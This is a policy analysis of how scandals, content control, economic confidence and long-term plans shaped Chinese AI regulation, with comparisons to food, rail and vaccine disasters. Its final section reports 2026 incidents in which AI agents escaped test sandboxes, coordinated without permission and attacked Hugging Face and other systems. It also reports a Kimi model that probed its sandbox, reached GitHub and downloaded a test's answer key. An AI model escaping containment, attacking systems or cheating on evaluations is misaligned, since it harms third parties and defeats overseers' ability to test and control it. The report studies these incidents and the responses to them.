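| Recommendation algorithm rule, December 2021: main text | Dispute with Toutiao, December 2016 | About 365 | About 1,830 | Committee work from 2019, party plan of 2020 | Official concern, with little public anger |
| The same rule: worker clause | Exposé on delivery riders, September 2020 | About 300 | About 480 | Rule already under way | Added a clause |
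| Deep synthesis rules, November 2022 | No single event | – | – | Party plan of 2020 | – |
| Generative AI measures, July 2023 | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 84 or fewer | 225 | None for chatbots | Triggered the rule, without a scandal |
| Labelling measures, March 2025 | No single event | – | – | Draft of September 2024 | – |
| AI companion rules, April 2026 | Lawsuit over a death in Florida, October 2024 | None known | About 535 | Existing protections for minors | Foreign case that helped prompt the rule |
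| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 (not binding) | Spread of OpenClaw, with a first warning on 5 February | – | 92 after the warning | AI+ policy of August 2025 | May have sped them up, without a major scandal |

Officials sometimes reacted before they issued any order. For example, they sent investigators to Baidu two days after the first press reports. The first order in the ChatGPT row is an instruction to Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to keep the chatbot off their platforms. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, dates it to February 2023 or earlier.

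The three rules that a scandal triggered or sped up came out 56 to 80 days later. Where public anger only added a clause to a much larger document, the binding text took more than a year because the clause had to wait for the rest. This reasoning is partly circular, since the short interval after Zao is one reason to think the app sped up the audiovisual rules. The Baidu case is better evidence because a drafter's account of the stalled advertising measures supports the dates.

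All the rules that a domestic scandal clearly influenced date from 2021 or earlier. Regulators may no longer have needed a scandal to get started, since by 2022 they had a registry, a standards committee working on AI and several earlier rules to build on. Censors may also have kept more cases quiet, or Chinese companies may have become more careful.

### Why a list of rules exaggerates the effect of scandals

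The table lists rules and earlier events that might have caused them, so it leaves out scandals that brought no matching rule, such as the death of the doctor Li Wenliang. It therefore cannot show how likely a scandal is to produce a rule. Four domestic scandals influenced the rules in the table, but those four could be half of China's scandals of similar size in those years, if there were four others, or only a tenth, if there were 36 others.

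The best research on these rules has the same limitation. Sheehan uses a method he calls "reverse engineering", in which he breaks a finished regulation into terms and requirements and traces each one back to its origin. This works well for finding where a clause came from, but it misses any clause that the public demanded and officials refused to write.

Looking backwards also makes the state seem faster than it is. When a rule appears within weeks of a scandal, the connection is easy to notice. The link was much less obvious when the labour ministry proposed a full rule on platform work six years after the exposé on riders, and an even slower response might go unrecognised. Analysts may also make false matches, because with so many online controversies to choose from, they can usually find one that happened shortly before a given rule.

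A fairer test would start from a list of scandals, such as the roughly 600 cases of public concern that People's Daily Online counted in 2016, and follow each for several years. Without such a study, the table can help compare the roles that scandals played, but not estimate the chance that the next one will lead to a rule.

### Content control as the standing motive

Sheehan gives more weight to the party's long-standing concern with what people read and watch. He describes Chinese AI policy as a funnel with four layers. Real-world events create a need for policy, and the ideas of Xi and the party determine how officials understand that need. Academics, journalists and companies then argue over what to do, and the bureaucracy writes the rule. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. A scandal is one kind of event at the top of the funnel, and it is more likely to produce an AI rule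 if officials can see it as a content problem.

This fits much of the table. Content control is the main subject of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and audiovisual services, and a large part of the search rules and the generative AI measures. It also explains why the CAC responded to complaints about Zao's use of people's faces with a rule on misleading videos.

The party's worry about online content does not explain the advertising measures or the worker clause well, and it only partly explains the companion rules, which deal with emotional dependence and suicide as well as illegal content. It also explains little about timing, because the party worried about online content throughout the decade. The CAC issued its search rules eight weeks after the press took up Wei's story, not after the earlier exposés of Baidu. A constant worry also cannot explain why the CAC,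 according to Sheehan, left much to companies' self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and then became far more interventionist from 2020 to 2022.

### Loosening when behind, tightening when confident

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes such changes to how China's leaders see their own position. The leaders relax controls to help companies grow when they think Chinese technology is behind, and reassert control when they feel strong. The economy also matters, because strict rules are easier to bear when growth is high. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods, and the rules in the table can be matched to these periods.

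| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Audiovisual rules; draft likeness clause |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Generative AI measures; draft labelling measures |
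| From early 2025 | Competitive again, after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Labelling measures; companion rules; opinions on agents |

The generative AI measures are the best evidence for this theory. The CAC's draft of April 2023 set requirements that no company could meet. Scholars then held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The economic planning agency signed the softer final text second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat this as a sign of its growing influence, since the order of signatures on a major Chinese regulation partly reflects the power of the agencies. The planning agency was also promoting a system to check how new rules would affect the economy and business confidence.

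But the strict draft came out more than four months after ChatGPT had shaken the leaders' confidence. The theory therefore explains the agencies' revisions better than it explains why the CAC proposed the text. The labelling measures raise a similar problem. Singer and Sheehan present them as an early sign of tighter control after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, but the CAC had published the draft measures in September 2024, when China was still trying to catch up. Renewed confidence therefore cannot have prompted the measures, though it may have made the final version easier to adopt.

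The period since early 2025 is a weak test of the theory because Chinese AI looks strong, which favours control, while the economy looks weak, which favours leniency. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that this makes policy harder to predict. The companion rules, for example, added fines but relaxed the limits on using conversations as training data. Almost any mix of strict and lenient clauses would have been consistent with the theory.

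They suggest another reason why regulators might relax controls on chatbots. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so a single politically unacceptable answer threatens the party less than a viral post. This reason does not depend on confidence or growth, and it would also help explain why the CAC accepted more filings while keeping its political requirements. Companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

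The Zao case shows that a scandal can produce a rule even in a permissive period. However, the audiovisual rules were vague and put little burden on companies. Leaders who want growth may still allow a quick response to public anger, as long as it does not hold back the industry.

### Angela Zhang on lenient law and late enforcement

Angela Zhang argues that China's AI laws are much gentler than they look. In her view, China controls information strictly but treats the industry leniently in most other respects. The state makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little interest in regulating them harshly. She wrote in 2024 that the generative AI measures did little to protect the public. She thought they served mainly to show investors and local governments that the leadership wanted AI to grow, and to coordinate the agencies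 and companies involved.

She supports this with evidence about enforcement. Eleven companies received permission to launch chatbots on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. By January 2024 regulators had approved more than 40 models. Lawyers told her that from late 2023 many companies only had to register a security assessment with a local CAC office, rather than get a licence before launch. She also found no case in which the authorities had used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringing someone's rights.

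Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. The measures exempt internal use and services for businesses, and Angela Zhang takes the difference as a sign of how much AI they leave unregulated. Some of the unapproved models may have been waiting for a decision, so the figures do not show how many were in use without oversight.

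Her broader model of Chinese regulation has three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She told Tech Policy Press that she wanted a framework that would outlast any particular law, because laws and the intensity of enforcement keep changing. Officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they follow signals from above and tend to be lenient until those signals change. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, published by The Strategist, she explains that information travels poorly up the hierarchy, so regulators often wait until a problem has become serious, when changing course is disruptive. The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and she sees few if any benefits from it.

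The Baidu and delivery rider cases fit her account well. State television had exposed Baidu's medical advertising in 2008, and sociologists had studied riders for years, but regulators acted forcefully only after public outrage. The Toutiao case fits too, because regulators left the app largely alone for years and then blocked downloads.

Other rows fit less well. The industry ministry summoned Zao's owner within days, before there was much evidence that the app had harmed anyone. The CAC drafted the companion rules before any Chinese death had become as well known as the American ones. TC260 published draft security guidelines for agents like OpenClaw less than two months after the first warning about it. The consultation ran from 31 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent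 agents*. Regulators seem to act earlier on dangers that their own agencies monitor, such as misleading content and insecure software, than on harm to patients or workers, whom other agencies are supposed to protect.

Her claim that AI rules give the public little protection has also become less accurate. She wrote before the CAC required companion services to contact someone when a user is at risk of suicide, and before it punished ByteDance's apps for missing labels. She did expect the government to act decisively once a danger became obvious, but her main worry was that the harm might be hard to reverse by then.

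### Long-term legislative plans

Official plans are a better guide to what China will regulate than to when. The CAC published drafts on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis within about thirteen months of the Central Committee's 2020 outline. The State Council's more general 2017 plan called for a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030. By 2025 China had binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots.

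But the plans left out important developments. Nobody could have anticipated ChatGPT's popularity when the 2020 outline was written, yet the CAC wrote a rule for chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Planned laws also don't always pass. The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in June 2023, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an expert draft that August, but the government then put the law off.

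Plans also depend partly on the other causes. An agency may have worked on a topic for years before it appears in a national plan, as the CAC had on both subjects in the 2020 outline, and an earlier scandal may have helped that agency make its case. The face-swapping clip and Zao both came before the outline, so they may have influenced the deep synthesis rules indirectly.

### What "problem-driven" means

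*Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026) describes China's approach from inside the country's policy world. Zhang, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the approach "problem-driven", focused on applications, and iterative. Regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", and each new rule builds on earlier ones. The concerns were information bubbles and unfair competition for recommendation algorithms, misinformation and stolen identities for realistic fakes, and dependence and manipulation for human-like chatbots.

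Calling the rules "problem-driven" covers more of the table than a theory based on scandals, because a problem need not make anyone angry. Officials can learn of one from foreign lawsuits or a check of badly configured software. But the description is hard to test, because almost any rule responds to some problem. It also doesn't explain why regulators acted on dangerous delivery times in 2021 and not five years earlier. Zhang Linghan was also writing for a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily and presented China's approach as a model for other countries, so Zhang had reason to leave out slow or weak responses.

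The claim about hypothetical risks is mostly correct for the binding rules, because the CAC wrote each of them for products that people were already using. Non-binding documents do address hypothetical risks. For example, the CAC cited a possible loss of control when it explained its opinions on agents.

No single cause explains everything in the table, partly because each helps explain a different aspect of the rules. Content control and official plans best predict which subjects regulators take up. Confidence and the economy help explain how strict the final text is. Scandals mostly affect when a rule comes out and which additional groups it protects. A forecast based only on scandals would have missed the rules on deep synthesis, chatbots, labelling and agents.

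### Poisoned milk and the Food Safety Law

None of the internet and AI scandals involved proven harm on the scale of China's worst failures in food, transport and medicine. Three of those failures show how the state behaves when the danger is greater, although one of them, a vaccine case, had no confirmed deaths.

| | Melamine in milk, 2008 | Wenzhou train crash, 2011 | Changsheng vaccines, 2018 |
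|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and exposure | 6 infants dead and about 300,000 ill | 40 dead and 172 injured | No confirmed deaths; about 215,000 children in Shandong received a substandard vaccine |
| Main punishments | 21 people convicted, two of whom were executed | 54 people disciplined | Fines and confiscations of 9.1 billion yuan; executives arrested; dozens of officials disciplined |
| Earlier draft | Food safety bill before the legislature since December 2007 | No major rail safety bill before the legislature | No separate vaccine bill, but State Council rules from 2005 |
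| Time to a new national law | 170 days | No new law in the following years | 349 days |
| Similar failures afterwards | Melamine found again in 2010, but no poisoning on the same scale | No comparable high-speed collision in the following decade | No comparable scandal at a vaccine maker in the first years after the law |

Melamine is a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical. Standard tests estimated protein from nitrogen, so suppliers could water down milk and add melamine to hide the dilution. The chemical gave babies kidney stones. Sanlu, one of China's largest dairy companies, had received complaints since December 2007. Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang on 2 August 2008, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened, but the city did not inform the province until 9 September. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned part of Sanlu, alerted its own government, which contacted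 Beijing. On 11 September a Shanghai newspaper named Sanlu, and the health ministry issued a public warning.

The State Council issued a regulation on dairy safety on 9 October, 28 days later. That is half the time the CAC took to write its search rules, even though a State Council regulation has higher legal force. The legislature passed the Food Safety Law on 28 February 2009.

The scandal did not trigger that law. The State Council had begun revising older food hygiene legislation in 2004, the year fake infant formula killed at least a dozen babies in Fuyang, Anhui province. Legislators had already read the new bill twice when the Sanlu story broke. They then strengthened it, for instance by banning the inspection exemptions that trusted brands, including Sanlu, had received. The bill needed four readings, one more than usual, so the scandal may have delayed it while improving it.

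In 2010 inspectors found more milk powder containing melamine, some of it left over from 2008 that should have been destroyed. Many parents continued to distrust Chinese formula and bought so much in Hong Kong that the territory limited travellers to two cans in 2013. Other food scandals followed. In 2024 a newspaper found that tankers were carrying cooking oil after fuel without being cleaned. The reforms probably made one kind of fraud much harder without making the whole food industry safe.

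### The Wenzhou crash and the rail ministry

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment that had a serious design flaw, so the system failed to show the train ahead. The rail ministry dismissed three local officials the next day. People were furious when workers buried part of the wreckage, and when rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive after officials had said there were no more signs of life.

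In August the State Council ordered safety checks, suspended approval of new rail projects and lowered train speeds. Its investigators published their findings in December, blaming the equipment's designers, the ministry and the local railway bureau. But the best-known prison sentences in the rail system were for bribery. The party had removed the rail minister, Liu Zhijun, for corruption five months before the crash, and he received a suspended death sentence in 2013.

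No new rail law followed the crash, though the State Council issued a regulation on railway safety 25 months later, in August 2013. The biggest change came in March 2013, when the government abolished the rail ministry, which had both run the trains and regulated their safety, and gave those functions to separate bodies. Officials had discussed breaking up the ministry for years, so the crash probably strengthened an existing proposal.

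The safety record since then is encouraging but not perfect. In June 2022 a high-speed train in Guizhou hit debris from a landslide and derailed, killing the driver, though the cause was different from the signalling failure at Wenzhou. In 2017 the railways restored a top speed of 350 km/h on the line between Beijing and Shanghai, which suggests the government saw the slower speeds as temporary.

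### Two vaccine scandals in two years

In March 2016 the public learned that a mother and daughter in Shandong had illegally traded hundreds of millions of yuan worth of vaccines, many of which had not been kept cold. The State Council amended its vaccine regulation the following month and barred wholesalers from the vaccine trade. The response was very fast, but it dealt mainly with distribution.

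The next scandal became public on 15 July 2018, when the national drug regulator announced that the company Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. Days later, provincial officials fined the company over an ineffective vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Regulators had known about that problem since the previous autumn. An essay about the company's owners spread widely online before censors removed it, and Xi publicly called the company's conduct vile.

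The market regulator published a draft vaccine law that November, 119 days after the first announcement, and the legislature passed it on 29 June 2019. It required companies to make every dose traceable and raised fines for fake vaccines to between 15 and 50 times the value of the goods. Of the three offline cases, this is the clearest example of a scandal triggering a national law, because there had been no separate bill before it. The 2016 amendment, though passed quickly, had not prevented a second scandal, because a rule about storage could not stop a manufacturer from falsifying records.

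### What changes when the harm is grave

Disasters outside the internet industry drew in higher-level officials. Ministries and the CAC handled most of the response to Baidu, Zao and the delivery platforms. The State Council led the response to the poisoned milk and ran the inquiry into the Wenzhou crash, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, met to discuss the Changsheng vaccines. The head of the national quality inspection agency resigned over the milk, and a deputy governor of Jilin province was among those dismissed over the vaccines.

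Punishments also become far heavier. Courts sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison. China executed two men, one for making and selling a melamine powder for adulterating milk and the other for selling adulterated milk. Changsheng's penalty was 91,000 times the maximum fine in the recommendation algorithm rule. But officials responsible for oversight more often face demotion than trial when they fail to prevent a disaster.

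National laws become more likely after a scandal or disaster, but the number of deaths does not predict them well. The Wenzhou train crash killed forty people and no law followed, while the Changsheng vaccine scandal led to a law without a confirmed death. Changsheng's vaccines gave hundreds of thousands of families reason to worry, and the main offender was a private company. At Wenzhou, the state had designed the equipment, run the trains and supervised their safety, so reorganising the railways may have been a more direct remedy than a new law.

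Reorganisation usually takes years. After the poisoned milk scandal, the State Council set up a food safety commission in 2010, and in 2013 it put most food and drug supervision under one agency. In the vaccine case, the main reorganisation came four months before the scandal, when the government merged several regulators in March 2018. The new structure had barely started work when the scandal broke.

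Serious harm does not make the state more tolerant of people who organise. Zhao Lianhai, whose son fell ill from the tainted milk, set up a website for affected parents. In November 2010 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for disturbing social order. He was later released on medical parole.

These disasters differ from the internet cases in more than severity. Food, rail and drug regulators were long established, and investigators could identify what had gone wrong. A laboratory can test milk for melamine, and an inspector can compare a vaccine's records with the factory's equipment. Beijing's market regulator had no comparable test for whether a delivery algorithm gave riders enough time.

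## How China responded when AI agents escaped their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

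Two other American companies soon made similar disclosures. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had reached the systems of three organisations, and Meta reported on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw at another company, according to a timeline by Andrey (2026), who writes the newsletter *Last Week in AI*. Chinese officials could treat these incidents as a foreign problem until the day after Meta's report, when a security firm announced that a Chinese model had also escaped a test.

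### Moonshot's model reaches the internet

Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and then published the weights for anyone to download. Frontier Security, an American firm, tested how well the model could defend computer systems. The test was meant to run offline, but a configuration error left an internet connection open. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model probed its surroundings and found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It downloaded the test's answer key and read the solution but, unlike the American models, did not attack anyone.

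Frontier Security said it had used the default settings of test software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute rejected this, saying that users have to configure the software themselves. Either way, K3 went through an opening that people had left, so "escape" somewhat overstates what happened.

The firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, still found the case alarming because K3 was already public and lacked safeguards. He called it "a very good hacking model" in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by government testers, had found the model well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. Singer may be right about the missing safeguards, but the test he described measured the model's willingness to cheat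 more than its skill at breaking into systems.

Frontier Security published its findings on Thursday 6 August, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. By Saturday morning, the news portal ifeng had carried a detailed account by 量子位 (QbitAI), *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026). QbitAI treated the story lightly. Its headline called K3 a star pupil that had left the sandbox only to look for answers, and the article reassured readers that the model had merely peeked. But it also explained that safety now depended on what a model might do to finish a task, as well as on what it might say.

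No Chinese agency is known to have announced a summons, an investigation or a penalty, and neither QbitAI nor the foreign press mentioned one. Moonshot did not immediately comment. Regulators may have spoken to the company privately, as they did with two companies whose security reviews they finished quietly after 2021. But they had little reason to make an example of Moonshot. K3 had harmed nobody, an American firm had run the test in its own environment, and the checks that chatbots must pass before release in China do not cover this kind of behaviour.

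Officials had also publicly supported Moonshot and its K3 model. Two days after the launch, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 as close to the world's leading closed models. When American officials accused Moonshot of copying from US models, the commerce ministry rejected the charge (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). A public reprimand in August would have embarrassed a company the government had just defended.

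The public heard about the Moonshot case, but it had no victim, caused no visible anger and never became a scandal. Censors do not appear to have suppressed it, since the article stayed on a major portal.

### How Chinese media covered the American incidents

The attack on Hugging Face received much more attention in China, partly because Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse it. The company first tried hosted American models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, explains that those models blocked the material because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

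State-led channels on Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese one. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had "saved the day", which probably exaggerates its role. Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that GLM-5.2 had helped the company contain the attack quickly, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the investigators' reports and found no evidence that open models had contributed much to the defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used the model mostly to work out afterwards what had happened.

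The patriotic version makes open models look like a safety measure. Any Chinese official who wanted to restrict the release of model weights would have to justify this just after state media had praised an open model for helping an American company. ChinaTalk expects no major reversal of China's support for open models unless there is a sudden incident.

On 29 August, *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, published a prominent and more sober report on the attack. OpenAI and the outside investigators had released detailed findings, with Chinese translations, three days earlier. The newspaper pointed out that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It asked how companies could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from making the danger worse by working together, but it did not propose any rules.

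The newspaper's silence on policy is weak evidence about what ministries are doing. ChinaTalk takes it as a sign that decision-makers did not yet consider the problem urgent, but a month earlier, China's standards administration had already put a mandatory standard for AI agents on its work plan.

The same newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who wanted companies to treat every agent as a possible insider threat and limit its access. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, had made similar points in July. The agents' persistence worried him most, because a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures but an agent can keep trying. He called for hard limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access, and for more careful disclosure of AI incidents. He also disagreed that the main lesson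 was that Chinese models were better than American ones.

On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster China Central Television, published a long attack on Anthropic. It portrayed the company as a tool of Washington's AI race and said its leaders had an "American disease", the belief that their moral superiority entitled them to decide humanity's future. The channel also accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue when it treated users differently by region. It wanted China and the United States to agree on a scientific definition of a safety threat, so that an American company could not decide which models counted as unsafe.

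The commentary appeared about a month before a planned summit between Xi and President Trump, so it was probably meant partly for American negotiators. It accepted that AI safety was a real subject but disputed who should define it. That position allows Chinese regulators to write their own safety rules, though the commentary put no pressure on them to do so soon.

None of this coverage resembled the 2017 press campaign against Toutiao, which called for tighter regulation of a Chinese product. In 2026 the company at fault was American, and Chinese agencies had no power over its laboratories.

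### Official steps from July to November

Chinese officials had begun to talk about losing control of AI before OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must remain under human control, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum* identifies the speech as his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI, though in January he had raised the same danger about future technologies in general. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in only the day before the speech, and OpenAI's admission came four days later.

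Xi's meaning is also uncertain. DigiChina cautions that the speech does not clearly show concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An official who warns about control may be thinking of political control, cybersecurity or dependence on foreign technology.

The table lists several official steps that followed. It includes the standard for agents and a court opinion because both could affect companies more directly than the better-known statements.

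| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on companies? | Link to an incident | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 28 July | Plan for a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents | Yes, once finished and in force | None known | Agent safety was already a TC260 priority for 2026 |
| By 10 September | Regulator's warnings on loss of control and biological risks | No | None known | The 2025 framework already covered loss of control |
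| 14 September | Version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework | No | Preface names none | Yes, as part of a yearly series |
| Between mid-September and 25 October | Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability | Indirectly, through court cases | None known | Unclear |
| 3 November | Planning agency's statement on standards and legislation | No | None known | Yes, the agency had promised a faster law in July |
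| November | Essay in the party journal *Qiushi* | No | Refers to signs of models escaping human constraints | Unclear |

The mandatory standard could have the most legal force. On 28 July, a weekly industry bulletin from a national engineering centre for industrial control security reported that the standards administration had recently approved work on "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". The bulletin called it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. The news came a week after OpenAI's admission, but that is very little time to prepare a formal plan, and TC260 had already proposed standards on agent security that spring. The incident may have strengthened the case for making the standard mandatory, but this isn't stated in any public document.

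The standard's title refers to applications of agents, which suggests that it will mainly cover products in use. It may therefore not cover internal tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from. China's 2023 generative AI measures would not have covered that test either.

In September, China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and about risks involving AI and biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Companies can learn from such a warning what worries officials, but it doesn't require them to do anything. No agent in the summer's incidents had done anything with biology, so the regulator was apparently looking at frontier AI more broadly and not only responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

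### Version 3.0 of the safety framework

TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September, at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week. The CAC guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 had released the earlier versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so a new one would almost certainly have appeared that month even without any incident.

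The framework lists risks and recommends countermeasures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a governance "toolbox" and not a new law, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) made the same point about the second. But Carnegie also suggested that the framework could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations. This happened with the draft AI companion rules, which turned some of the concerns in version 2.0 into duties.

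The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that in a year AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that AI-assisted hacking had become more automated and could happen on a larger scale. It adds that dangers in computer networks were spreading to the physical world as AI became more closely connected to it. It also describes models that learn, optimise and improve themselves in an accelerating process, and says people should watch carefully whether the speed and direction of this process go beyond what they can predict and control.

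This description fits the summer's incidents, but the preface does not name OpenAI, Hugging Face, Moonshot or any other company. The description would also fit OpenClaw, or Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April.

The framework has separate safety guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) highlighted agents in its headline. Much of the appendix could come from TC260's earlier work on agent threats, so it is not good evidence that the committee rewrote the framework after July.

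The principle of preventing loss of control had also entered the framework earlier, in 2025, alongside a principle of trustworthy use. In China Daily's account of that version, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang also mentioned humanity's long-term survival in a commentary on the CAC's website. Version 3.0 keeps China's usual balance between safety and growth. Its opening principles describe innovation as the first priority and risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance.

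### Courts, legislation and *Qiushi*

The Supreme People's Court also addressed who should pay when AI causes harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under the court's opinion, the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. But according to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take compared with its user. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body.

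If a Chinese company's agent broke into another firm's servers, the victim would have to show that the company had been careless, for example by giving the agent unnecessary internet access. The agent's high autonomy would make that easier to argue. The risk of liability gives companies a financial reason to contain their agents, but a court would apply the opinion only after the harm was done, and the victim would need evidence that the developer might hold.

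On 3 November the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The agency's spokesperson had already promised on 31 July to speed up the AI Law, according to the same industry bulletin. In July the spokesperson also praised Moonshot and DeepSeek for their large open models and spoke of balancing development and safety. Standards for the whole life cycle could eventually cover training and internal tests, which would be an important change, but the November statement did not require any laboratory to do anything.

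Later that month *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

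The idea was already familiar in Chinese policy circles. Apart from Wang's commentary, an earlier report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, had warned that advanced AI could endanger "even human survival". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another from Cambridge University led that report. In November, the idea appeared in a more authoritative publication, *Qiushi*. Officials across the country read it as a guide to the party's thinking, so an essay there makes it safer for an agency to propose rules on loss of control, although it does not specify what those rules should be.

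### What Chinese companies did

Companies took more concrete steps than regulators did. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

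Z.ai gave selected security partners access during those two weeks, which let them evaluate the model before everyone else could download it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this restriction was temporary. Once Z.ai published the weights, it could no longer choose who used GLM-5.3 or withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

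Other companies acted in the autumn. By mid-October ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and DeepSeek was trying to reduce reward hacking, in which agents get a good score without doing the task properly. By 29 October, 12 weeks after Frontier Security's disclosure, Moonshot had put limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi, according to Concordia AI. The limits address Singer's complaint about missing safeguards, so the incident may well have influenced them. But Moonshot cannot impose new limits on copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

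Most of these measures deal with people who might misuse a model, whereas the incidents involved models doing things nobody had asked for. Limits on hacking would not necessarily have stopped K3 from copying an answer key, because it did not have to hack anything. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking addresses this problem more directly. Better test environments would also help. Frontier Security recommended blocking all but necessary network connections by default and checking what a model did as well as its score. Concordia AI had already found in May that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

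It is hard to tell how voluntary the companies' steps were. Officials had consulted Z.ai and other companies in July about limiting foreign access to top models, so Z.ai may have expected regulators to watch its next release. Chinese companies had also made general promises before the incidents. An industry alliance published safety commitments in December 2024 and expanded them in July 2025 to include preventing frontier AI risks, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. Despite those promises, Moonshot released K3 without the safeguards that Frontier Security expected.

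The models' growing abilities explain the companies' behaviour at least as well as the incidents do. Z.ai justified its delay by pointing to what GLM-5.3 could do. MiniMax gave a similar reason when it restricted M4 in December.

### Whether policy changed

There is strong evidence that officials' language changed, though the change began before July. The 2025 framework had already addressed loss of control in its principles, and Xi spoke about it in January and again on 17 July. The incidents gave officials a real example of a danger they had previously described in theory, and the *Qiushi* essay discussed the subject in a more authoritative publication.

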